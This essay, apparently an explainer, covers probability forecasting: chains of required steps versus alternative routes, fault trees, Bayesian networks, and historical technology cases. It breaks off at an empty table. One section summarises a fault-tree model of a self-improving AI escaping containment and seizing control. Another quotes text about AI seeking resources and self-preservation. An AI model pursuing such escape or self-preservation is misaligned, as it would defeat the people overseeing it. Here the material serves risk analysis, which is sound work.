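The variety of the examples also affects estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some people how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". For other people, the cities named were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants and many such questions, varied examples produced higher estimates than similar ones. In a pilot study, the average estimate for questions with no examples fell between the two.

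Support theory still describes many cases well. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), for example, unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel. But a longer list is not always more persuasive. Listing three versions of one training method might make a reader think of AI progress more narrowly. A list ranging from new training methods to brain emulation and genetic enhancement might raise the reader's estimate, even if the last two have no chance of arriving by the deadline. Some of that increase could be justified, because varied routes usually share fewer causes of failure. That justification does not apply to the Italian traveller's case, because both questions covered every city in Europe.

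### Judging the whole or the parts

The experiments seem to conflict because they set different tasks. Bar-Hillel's participants already knew the probability of each draw and had to judge the combination. The physicians had to judge the probability of each part, and someone else added up their estimates. The table gives the error to expect in each case. These experiments did not test a chain judged by its parts, so that entry is an inference from the medical results.

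| Question | Judged as a whole, with the odds of each part in view | Judged part by part, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Will all the steps happen? | Too high | Too low, if the forecaster lists ways to fail and overrates each |
| Will at least one route work? | Too low | Too high, if the forecaster overrates each listed route |

Small errors of the second kind can create a large disagreement. In the automated AI research example, the chain can fail first at engineering (5%), experiments (9.5%), ideas (26%) or strategy (12%), which leaves the 48% chance of success. A forecaster who overrates each of these failure chances by a quarter puts success at 35%. The routes can succeed through scaffolding (30%), through the data flywheel if scaffolding fails (17.5%), or through learning from attempts if both fail (10.5%), for a total of 58%. A forecaster who overrates each of these chances of success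 by a quarter puts the total at 73%. Both forecasters make the same mistake, but the gap between their forecasts grows from 10 percentage points to 38.

### Does taking a question apart make the answer better?

Most of these experiments compared people's answers with one another, so they show that judgements are inconsistent but not which version is closer to the truth. To find out whether decomposition helps, researchers need questions with known answers.

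*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) describes two early experiments. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked people for facts such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States processed in 1972. People who were told how to split the question into smaller ones did better, especially when they knew almost nothing about the subject. Gettys, Michel and Steiger compared people's direct judgements with probabilities calculated from the same data. For questions about students' heights, scores, sex and subjects, the direct judgements were almost as accurate as the calculated probabilities. The calculation was clearly better only in a more artificial task about drawing from urns.

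The tobacco result is encouraging for someone facing an unfamiliar question, but it may not apply to chains of probabilities. A person who estimates a quantity in pieces may guess one piece too high and another too low, so the errors partly cancel. In a chain, the forecaster's errors often come from one general belief and are in the same direction.

In their own test of probability judgments, Burns and Pearl asked 107 undergraduates pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their mother had blue eyes and whether they had blue eyes too. Then 58 graduate students estimated the proportions. For the eye-color pair, some estimated what proportion of undergraduates with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes, and others estimated what proportion of blue-eyed undergraduates had blue-eyed mothers. Burns and Pearl could calculate each proportion from the answers to the opposite set of questions and compare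 it with the direct estimate.

Neither method was clearly better, since only nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference and the calculated estimate was better in five of them. Burns and Pearl concluded that "not every division leads to a conquest". Their experiment tested whether it helps to reverse the direction of a conditional probability, not whether it helps to split a forecast into successive steps. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a number is better because someone calculated it from parts. The parts can be harder to judge than the whole. For example, a forecaster may have a reasonable sense of when AI will automate research, but none of how good AI would be at strategy in a world where it had already mastered ideas.

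The same data are consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that people prefer middling probabilities. In 65% of cases, the true proportion was closer to 0% or 100% than the average estimate was. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar tendency when they asked people for the probability that various quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, lay beyond a stated value. Statements that people gave an average probability of 34% were true 26% of the time. If forecasters judge AI routes in the same way, they will overestimate the probability of the unlikely ones.

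But telling forecasters to use more extreme numbers could easily make things worse. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. A lecture on probability and overconfidence helped somewhat, but not enough. Five independent steps have a 95% chance of all succeeding if each has a 99% chance, but only a 21% chance if each has a 73% chance. A forecaster who has read about the multiple-stage fallacy and raises every step to 99% may therefore go from greatly underestimating the overall chance to greatly overestimating it.

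None of these trials involved forecasts of technology decades ahead, where forecasters get little feedback and may not know the right steps. A closer test would randomly assign forecasters to give either a direct probability or a chain estimate for the same technology questions, then score both against what happened. The questions would need to include many developments that happened and many that did not, because a method that always gives low probabilities would score well if most of them never happened.

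### Checking "and" against "or"

Some errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

where "A or B" includes the case in which both happen. A forecaster, whether a person or an AI system, can answer the four questions separately, and a mismatch shows that at least one answer is wrong.

Passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy, because the two anchoring errors can cancel. Suppose A and B are independent, with chances of 60% and 50%. The chance that both happen is then 30%, and the chance that at least one happens is 80%. A forecaster who anchors on the individual chances might instead say 45% and 65%. Those answers also add up to 110%, and they would be correct if A and B had a strong shared cause. The test reveals the error only if the forecaster has said that the events are independent.

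Checks with only two possibilities can also be too easy. The medical students' probabilities for survival and death added up to within one percentage point of 100%, while the physicians' probabilities for four outcomes for the same patient added up to 164%. Asking separately about each route, about "none of these", and about the outcome as a whole is a harder test, and is more likely to reveal a forecaster whose answer depends on how many routes are listed.

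## Argument maps, fault trees and probability networks

Drawing a forecast as a diagram makes the forecaster decide how its parts fit together, which a written argument can leave vague. Philosophers draw argument maps to show how reasons support a conclusion, and engineers draw fault trees to show how events lead to an accident. Both have a single item at the top and branches below it, so a reader can easily mistake one for the other and do the wrong calculation.

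### Reasons and routes

Premises in an argument map are *linked* if they support the conclusion only together. "A data flywheel improves any model that has enough research records to learn from" and "this company has enough records" are linked, because neither is much reason to expect better models without the other. Premises are *convergent* if each supports the conclusion separately, so one still counts if another proves worthless. For example, the rising share of code that AI writes and the forecasts of people who study AI progress are convergent reasons to expect automated AI research by the end of 2028.

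Linked premises resemble required steps, but if one of them is false, only that particular argument collapses. Its conclusion may still be true.

Convergent reasons are even easier to mistake for alternative routes. A second reason is only further evidence of how likely the event already was, and doesn't make the event itself more likely as a second workable route would. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%, and the coding figures are twice as likely to appear if automation will arrive by the deadline as if it won't. The forecast should rise to 46%, and a second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise it to 63%. But if the experts based their forecasts on the same coding figures, their agreement adds little. Someone who gave each reason a 50% chance of being sound and applied the formula for routes would get 75%, which is meaningless as a forecast because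 a sound reason doesn't bring automation about.

### A small AND-OR tree

An AND-OR tree shows how an event could happen, with some items that need everything below them and others that need only one thing. This one extends the earlier example in which automated AI research needs engineering and a source of ideas:

- Automation by the deadline needs both of these:
  - AI can do the engineering (90%)
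  - AI can supply ideas, by at least one of two routes:
    - Better scaffolding works (50%) and there is enough computing power (50%)
    - A data flywheel works (40%) and there is enough computing power (50%)

Suppose that the four items are independent. Working upwards gives the first route a 25% chance and the second 20%. If the routes were independent too, there would be a 40% chance that at least one works, and multiplying by 90% for engineering would give 36%. But computing power is a shared cause that appears on both branches, so the forecaster should count it only once. With enough computing power, there is a 70% chance that at least one route works, and without it neither works. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 31.5%.

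The tree also reveals its *blocking sets*, the smallest sets of failures that would prevent the event. To find them, the forecaster rewrites the tree in terms of failure and swaps "and" with "or". Automation fails if engineering fails or if both routes fail. The first route fails without scaffolding or without computing power, and the second fails without the flywheel or without computing power. Taking one failure from each route gives every way to block both, and crossing out any set that contains a smaller one leaves three blocking sets in all:

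- AI can't do the engineering.
- There isn't enough computing power.
- Scaffolding and the flywheel both fail.

When the top event is an accident, engineers look for the smallest sets of faults that would cause it, which they call *minimal cut sets*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, explains the term.

Computing power sits near the bottom of the tree, inside two apparent alternatives, but it is a required step because it forms a blocking set by itself. Raising its probability from 50% to 80% would add 19 percentage points to the forecast, while the same increase for scaffolding would add only 8.

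### What a Bayesian network adds

The tree treats each route as either enough or useless, but scaffolding might work well and still leave AI short of good ideas. A *Bayesian network* can represent this. Its arrows run from each event to the events that depend directly on it, and each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its "parents", the events with arrows pointing to it. Leaving computing power aside, a table for ideas might look like this:

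| Scaffolding works | Flywheel works | Chance that AI can supply ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| No | No | 5% |

An "or" gate is the special case in which the first three rows are 100% and the last is 0%. With scaffolding at 50% and the flywheel at 40%, the gate gives a 70% chance of ideas, but this table gives 47.5%. The 5% in the last row allows for a route that nobody listed.

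A forecaster can also use the network to revise the probability of an early claim after getting good evidence for a later one. If AI does start to supply good ideas, the probability that scaffolding works rises from 50% to 76%. Making this revision avoids Plantinga's mistake of keeping the old estimate. A shared cause needs only one node, with an arrow to everything it affects.

A probability network can require many judgements. An event with *n* yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2ⁿ rows, so two parents need four rows, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. For each row, the forecaster must estimate a probability in an imagined world, and people tend to adjust such probabilities too little. The "noisy-or" model reduces the work to one number per parent and one for unlisted causes, but it assumes that the parents act independently. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If no arrow or common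 parent connects scaffolding to the flywheel, they are independent in the network, even if the forecaster never considered whether they should be.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains the power to dominate the world and uses it catastrophically. Six conditions must all hold:

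1. Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. People build a "seed AI" able to start the process.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the six conditions, because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. Several of the conditions can be met in more than one way. A seed AI, for instance, could be a new design or an emulation of a human brain, and the tree has an "other" branch for kinds that nobody has proposed.

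Barrett and Baum were sometimes unsure which gate to draw. For example, they list four kinds of safety measure for a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. Perhaps any one would be enough, or perhaps the AI needs all four, since safe goals are little use if they later change. They marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Choosing the wrong gate can produce a large error even when the individual probabilities are accurate. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, this layer of protection fails 6% of the time when one measure is enough and 94% of the time when all four are necessary.

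It is easy to confuse "and" with "or". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but they use "and" when they restate this in the next sentence. "And" must be right, because either safeguard alone would stop the AI from gaining control.

The tree also shows that one decision, to encourage safety research, could affect 30 separate points at which attempts to make the AI's goals safe might fail. A forecaster who assigned those points independent probabilities would miss this shared influence.

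The tree covers only self-improving AI that seizes control, so a probability for its top event would be a lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe in general.

### From a map of disagreements to a working model

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the disputed hypotheses behind arguments about AI alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the map in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). It includes questions such as whether the first human-level AI will act like a single agent pursuing goals, and whether current machine learning methods can reach that level. The map has no probabilities, and its arrows stand for evidence and loose connections, so it is closer to an argument map than to a fault tree.

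Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that AI safety researchers rarely dispute. That makes sense in a map of disagreements, but a chain estimate built from the map would omit some of the steps that outsiders are most likely to doubt.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built on their map, using software that can also accept numbers. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers paths to "high-level machine intelligence", the speed of later progress, the effects of safety research, and ways people could lose control of AI. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the information-processing work people do in the economy.

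The part about paths is an AND-OR tree with dates in place of probabilities. It has six named methods, including current deep learning, simulated evolution and whole brain emulation, and a seventh branch for methods not yet invented. A method generally succeeds on the later of the dates when its hardware and software are ready, and machine intelligence arrives on the earliest date that any method succeeds.

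The MTAIR team noticed that both rules bias the forecast. Suppose six methods would all succeed in 2050, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earliest estimate will be 2040 about 98% of the time. Using the later date when two steps are both required creates the opposite error. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither. Random errors can therefore make a forecast with many alternative routes too optimistic, or one with a chain of required steps too pessimistic, even if the forecaster has no preference for middling numbers.

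The team also roughly estimated how often unlisted routes appear. Researchers had come up with six methods in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests about a 9% chance of a new one each year and roughly a 60% chance within a decade. But a new method would still have to work, and the team suggested it might take about 20 years to scale up, so the possibility of a new method would add almost nothing to a forecast for the next few years.

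Most of the methods depend on the same projection of computing power and the same judgement about how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level. A pessimistic view of either would rightly push back the forecast dates for several routes at once.

Some of the model's inputs are extrapolated trends or estimates adapted from a report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The team hoped to get others from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, describes a card-sorting exercise to check whether experts meant the same things by their terms. When the post was written, the team had tried the exercise only among themselves.

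The model can't represent feedback loops well, because its arrows can't run in a circle. For example, early AI might speed up economic growth, which would pay for more hardware and better AI. This is a serious omission because one of the main disputes is whether AI will accelerate its own progress.

### Extracting networks from text

Building these models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, estimates that formalising a single argument in the MTAIR style takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). It describes a prototype called AMTAIR that uses a language model to automate much of this work.

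AMTAIR first turns a text into an indented outline of claims, which a person can check, and then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. The outline uses a notation designed for argument maps, but Meyer changed its meaning so that lower items are causes of the ones above them instead of reasons to believe them. Without that change, the software would represent evidence for an event as a route to it.

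An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, uses a short passage to illustrate how much interpretation remains. According to the passage, advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, which could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One expert might extract a single chain from advanced AI to unaligned goals to catastrophe, while another might extract three contributing causes: seeking resources, self-preservation and failed alignment. Both readings are reasonable, but the second leaves open whether one cause would be enough for a catastrophe.

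When two people independently mapped the same texts, they agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. AMTAIR scored 0.75 to 0.80 for structure on well-organised arguments, where 1 means no omissions and no false additions. Its probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates 70% of the time, which is too imprecise for a long chain. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, but they give 3% if every estimate is 15 points too low and 38% if every estimate is 15 points too high.

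Even a small chain needs checking by hand. The thesis lists six probabilities for the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe and gives the total as 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%. AMTAIR also misses connections that an author leaves unstated, according to the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, and these may include the shared causes that matter most.

### Risk assessment in 2025 and 2026

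Recent work on AI risk borrows more directly from nuclear engineering. Besides fault trees, engineers use *event trees*, which start from an initial fault and branch on whether each safety system works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for practical decisions, such as which safeguards to fund first or how much risk to accept.

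AI companies already use this kind of logic to make safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's method, which tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" an essential part of a path to catastrophe. If it could not, the developer concludes that nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe, because the essential part "is still a barrier". The developer is relying on that part as a blocking set with one member.

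This works if the model can't help with the essential part at all. But if another tool can do the same job, the model doesn't *uniquely* enable that part either, and the part is no longer a barrier. The developer also has to be right that every path to the catastrophe includes that part.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that analysts with little evidence should do more than ask experts for probabilities, and promotes other ways to express uncertainty. A tree can be useful without numbers, because its blocking sets depend only on its gates.

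### Does mapping improve reasoning?

Some evidence suggests that argument mapping helps students. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Simon Cullen and colleagues studied Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in mapping arguments. On logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, these students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. That is a large effect, although the study was not a fully randomised trial. The test measured how well students understood other people's written arguments, not how well they made predictions.

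The evidence from forecasting is about which questions to ask. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports a 2024 study in which experts built simplified networks to find questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. By the study's measure, these questions were nine times as informative as typical ones from forecasting platforms. The measure depends on how far the experts expect to change their minds, so a question can count as informative even if their estimates are wrong.

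Risk modellers disagree about whether to ask experts for many small estimates or one large one. When a critic suggested asking experts for the total annual harm, Jakub Krys defended the detailed approach, citing what experts had said in workshops about narrower questions. Krys treated the reliability of combining the small estimates as a separate issue. None of this evidence shows whether drawing a map makes a forecast more accurate, and Meyer's thesis leaves AMTAIR's effect on group reasoning to future research.

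## Technologies where alternative routes did and did not arrive

A diagram can show which routes would be enough, but not how often one of them arrives in time. The history of technology should help us estimate this, but people remember successes better than failures. Suppose engineers bypassed 30 of 100 serious obstacles, and people later remember 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. They will recall 24 successes and 7 failures, and conclude that engineers bypass obstacles 77% of the time.

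The fairest cases to study are those where people described the obstacle and the proposed routes before anyone knew the result. This excludes some favourite examples, such as the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors. Six cases meet the condition reasonably well: the atomic bomb, chip lithography, COVID-19 vaccines, HIV vaccines, faster processors, and fusion power. A simple count of successes would hide that some routes worked many years after the promised date, and that some people reached a different goal from the one they had set.

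### Two materials and two designs for the atomic bomb

In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium, and no proven way to make enough of either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate because its mass differs from the rest by only about 1%. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that scientists had identified seven separation methods by 1941. Plutonium avoided this problem, because reactors could make it from ordinary uranium and chemists could then extract it, but scientists knew hardly anything about it.

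James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned against discarding methods early because the project might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders soon narrowed the uranium methods anyway to electromagnetic separation, which sorts charged uranium atoms with magnets, and gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through fine barriers. By the spring of 1944 neither had enriched uranium enough, and the project had missed all its initial delivery schedules.

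Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, then suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over as less promising. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use that slightly enriched uranium as their raw material. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to send uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. A forecaster who treated the three methods as alternatives that would each succeed or fail separately would have missed the combination that worked.

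The bomb also had a main design and a backup. The main design, the gun, fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and Los Alamos expected it to work with either metal. A small group worked on the backup, implosion, in which ordinary explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. At that rate, the chain reaction in a gun would begin before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the leaders accepted that a plutonium gun would never work, and Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. The first test succeeded a year later, on 16 July 1945.

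Implosion was a useful backup because its main difficulty was quite different from the gun's. The explosives had to push inwards evenly, which was a problem in fluid dynamics, and a high rate of spontaneous fission did not rule implosion out. The project had also kept the implosion group working while the gun still looked certain to succeed, so the work did not have to start from nothing.

Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944. It came about a year later than that. The delay mattered because the project had begun as a race against Germany, which surrendered two months before the test. A third design, the hydrogen bomb, also worked, but not until 1952. Oppenheimer had known from the start that it would come too late for the war.

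### Printing chips beyond the "limit" of light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature they can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k covers everything else, including the quality of the coating. In 1977 experts put k at 1.0, the largest practical aperture at 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength at 240 nanometres (nm). That gave a limit of 1,440 nm, and they expected X-rays or beams of electrons to take over soon.

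*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces how this prediction failed. The formula was correct, but the figure for the aperture depended partly on what chipmakers were used to. A wider aperture prints finer features but leaves less room for error in focusing, because the depth that stays in focus is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the feature size. With k at 1.0, that caps the aperture at 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. When they learned to manage with a depth equal to the feature size, the maximum aperture rose to 0.5 and the limit on feature size fell to 480 nm. New lens designs from Nikon and Canon made the larger apertures possible, and better coatings and process control reduced k.

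By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 200 nm and expected it to end the technology's lead within three or four years. This forecast was also wrong. Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* reported in 2010 that the best machines could print 38 nm features. Over the previous two decades, the aperture had grown from 0.5 to 1.35, while k had fallen from 0.7 to 0.27 and the wavelength from 365 to 193 nm. Together these changes made features about 13 times smaller. Shortening the wavelength, which had once seemed the only practical way forward, contributed a factor of 1.9, less than either of the other two changes.

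The replacements for ordinary light faced more difficulties. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that in 1997 an industry task force ranked extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) as the fourth most likely successor, behind X-rays, electron projection and ion projection. The table adds two routes that stayed closer to existing machines.

| Route | Main difficulty | What happened |
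|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Masks had to be as small as the circuit and sit within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the chip | IBM, NTT and Canon gave up |
| Electron projection | Too few wafers per hour | ASML left in 2001 and Nikon in 2005 |
| Ion projection | Too few wafers per hour, and expensive ion sources | Never entered mass production |
| 157 nm light | Lenses needed large, nearly perfect crystals | The industry favoured it from 1997 to 2003, then dropped it |
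| Immersion (193 nm light through water) | Experts had thought it impractical | In mass production by 2010 |
| EUV (13.5 nm light) | Weak light source | First products in 2019 |

Fine resolution alone did not make an alternative succeed. The engineer Fabian Pease points out that electron beams drew lines under 100 nm wide as early as 1960, yet expensive programmes to bring them into factories failed to displace light. In both electron and ion projection, the strength of the beam limited printing speed. EUV had a similar problem. Its machines make light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser, and for years the light was too weak to print wafers at an affordable cost.

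EUV survived largely because a few companies kept paying for it. In 2005, several researchers declared it "headed for failure", and a conference speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Canon stopped developing EUV machines in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving only ASML, a Dutch company. In 2012, Intel committed $4 billion to ASML's work. By then the field had narrowed from several technologies and companies to EUV and ASML.

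EUV did work, contrary to what sceptics expected, but they were right to doubt the schedule. An American consortium had aimed to have a factory-ready machine in 2004. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) quotes Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, admitting that he had forecast volume production for 2006 and was "13 years late". IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* gave 2009 as the target and warned that EUV might slip to 2012 if chipmakers adopted immersion. Chipmakers did adopt immersion, and EUV reached volume production in 2019, seven years after the later date.

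Immersion probably contributed to EUV's delay, since early success with one route can delay others that serve the same purpose. Once chipmakers could print smaller features with ordinary ultraviolet light, they needed EUV less urgently. They also learned to print one layer in several passes, which was slower and more expensive but kept chips improving.

The industry is still missing its projected dates. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use its next-generation machines, High-NA EUV, in mass production in 2025. Nenni (2026) writes in *ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production* that the machines are not yet ready for making processors and may never be ready in their original form.

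### COVID-19 vaccines, including the failures

In the spring of 2020, American officials expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take 12 to 18 months, which many experts thought optimistic. British regulators authorised the first RNA vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccines based on harmless viruses, inactivated coronavirus or proteins followed. India authorised a DNA vaccine in August 2021, although Ahuja and colleagues had given DNA vaccines as a whole only a 40% chance of success.

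People easily forget the COVID-19 vaccine candidates that failed. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it made some recipients test falsely positive for HIV. A month later Merck dropped two candidates that had produced weak immune responses. CureVac's RNA vaccine was only 48% effective, compared with the roughly 95% that Pfizer and Moderna had reported in their trials. By early 2023 the World Health Organization listed more than 180 candidates that had entered human trials, and about 50 had been authorised in at least one country.

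These failures had different causes, so one did not make the others much more likely. The candidates did share one large risk, because almost all of them taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had suggested that this would work, and it did. But when the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021 with a heavily altered spike, protection against infection fell for all of these vaccines at once.

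Whether the vaccines came on time depends on the goal. The US government wanted 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 60 million by the end of that month. Many people also hoped that vaccination would stop the virus from spreading. As new variants appeared, health officials put more emphasis on preventing severe illness, which the vaccines continued to do well.

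### Forty years of HIV vaccines

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, no HIV vaccine is on the market. Researchers have tried a variety of designs in large trials:

| Results | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A protein from the virus's surface | No protection in two trials |
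| 2007 | A cold virus carrying HIV genes, to train the immune cells that kill infected cells | Stopped early, with more infections among some vaccinated men |
| 2009 | A bird virus carrying HIV genes, plus a surface protein | 31% fewer infections |
| 2013 | DNA, then a cold virus | Stopped early, no protection |
| 2020 | A new version of the 2009 vaccine | Stopped early, no protection |
| 2021 and 2023 | A cold virus carrying pieces of many HIV strains | No significant protection in two trials |

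These designs all faced the same virus, so their chances of success were not independent. A forecaster who treated them as independent would have expected at least one clear success. HIV mutates so fast that one person can carry many variants, and a coat of sugars hides the stable parts of its surface. It also inserts its genes into human cells within days, so a vaccine has very little time to work. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, whereas most people recover from COVID-19. Forecasters could see that difference in advance, and it was a good reason to give HIV vaccines a lower chance of success.

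Two trials that reported results in 2021 give more direct evidence of the shared obstacle. Researchers gave people infusions of an antibody that blocks many strains of HIV. It cut infections with the most sensitive strains by about 75%, but it did not significantly reduce infections overall because the virus was too varied.

HIV vaccines were also slow to test. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases in less than four months. The HIV trial that reported in 2009 had begun in 2003, and its main analysis of about 16,000 people included only 125 infections. HIV researchers often waited five years or more for a result, while COVID-19 researchers could learn from one and start again within a year.

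Long-lasting protection against HIV came from a drug rather than a vaccine. In 2024 a trial of lenacapavir, an antiviral drug injected every six months, found no infections among more than 2,000 young women who received it. US regulators approved the drug for prevention the next year. A forecast of a long-lasting injection against HIV infection would therefore count as a very late success, even though a forecast of a vaccine would count as a failure.

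### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes per second. Intel's fastest chips sped up more than a hundredfold, from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004. In December 2000 Intel announced a new transistor that it expected to lead to 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. A few weeks later Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor.

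For decades, shrinking transistors had largely avoided this problem. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. When engineers made transistors 1.4 times smaller, they could reduce the capacitance and voltage by the same factor and run the clock 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then used half as much power, so twice as many could fit in the same area without producing more heat. In the early 2000s, voltages got so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off, and engineers could not lower the voltage much further. If they kept the voltage constant but still shrank the transistors and sped up the clock as before, the same area would produce twice as much heat.

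Engineers had several ways to make transistors switch faster, including new materials and new shapes, and some worked. But faster switching still produced heat, which continued to limit clock speeds. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz chip in October 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor briefly reached 6.2 GHz, and no commercial processor had reached 10 GHz.

Chipmakers changed their goal instead, and from 2005 they put two or more processing units, called cores, on each ordinary desktop chip. This gives more computing power for the same heat, but only for work that can be divided. If 90% of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Parallel chips were at least as good as faster clocks for graphics, and later for training neural networks, but they were a poor substitute in programs that have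 to do one step after another.

### Fusion power in late 2026

At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Researchers were already working on several kinds of magnetic container. The Soviet tokamak, a ring-shaped design, outperformed the others in the late 1960s, and lasers became another option in the 1970s. All these routes require heating a gas of light atoms to tens of millions of degrees or more and keeping it dense enough for long enough to release more energy than the heating used. For decades the hot gas escaped or became unstable sooner than researchers had hoped.

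In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. Its managers had hoped to do this by 2012. The result is "net energy" only relative to the light that reached the target, since the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) states that only one machine had achieved net fusion energy by August 2026.

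Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company that expects its tokamak, SPARC, to be the next. Stronger superconducting magnets allow SPARC to be much smaller than older designs of similar power. CFS had planned to finish SPARC in 2025, but Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that in August 2026 the company's chief executive said it was "about 80% complete". ITER, a much larger international tokamak in France, has slipped further. Its partners originally planned to start it up in 2016, and their 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034.

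Investors are funding several routes to fusion at once. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) calls CFS's latest funding round the largest for any fusion company since 2021. Tyler August's *Less Than 10 Years?* (2026) reports that the company has also applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s. Its rival Helion, which compresses the fuel differently, plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is skeptical of that promise. Trabish found that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become a commercial product.

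Having several fusion designs helps most with the first step, getting more energy out of the fuel than goes in. A commercial plant must also turn that energy into electricity, run for years despite radiation damage, and compete with other sources on price. Most designs must also make their own tritium fuel, a scarce form of hydrogen. Suppose three designs each have an independent 40% chance of reaching net energy by 2035, and if any of them do, there is a 25% chance of an affordable plant by that date. The chance of net energy is 78%, but the chance of an affordable plant is only about 20%. More designs could not raise the second figure above 25% unless they also made the later steps easier.

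### What went with success

| Goal | What the routes shared | What arrived | Timing | Did the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
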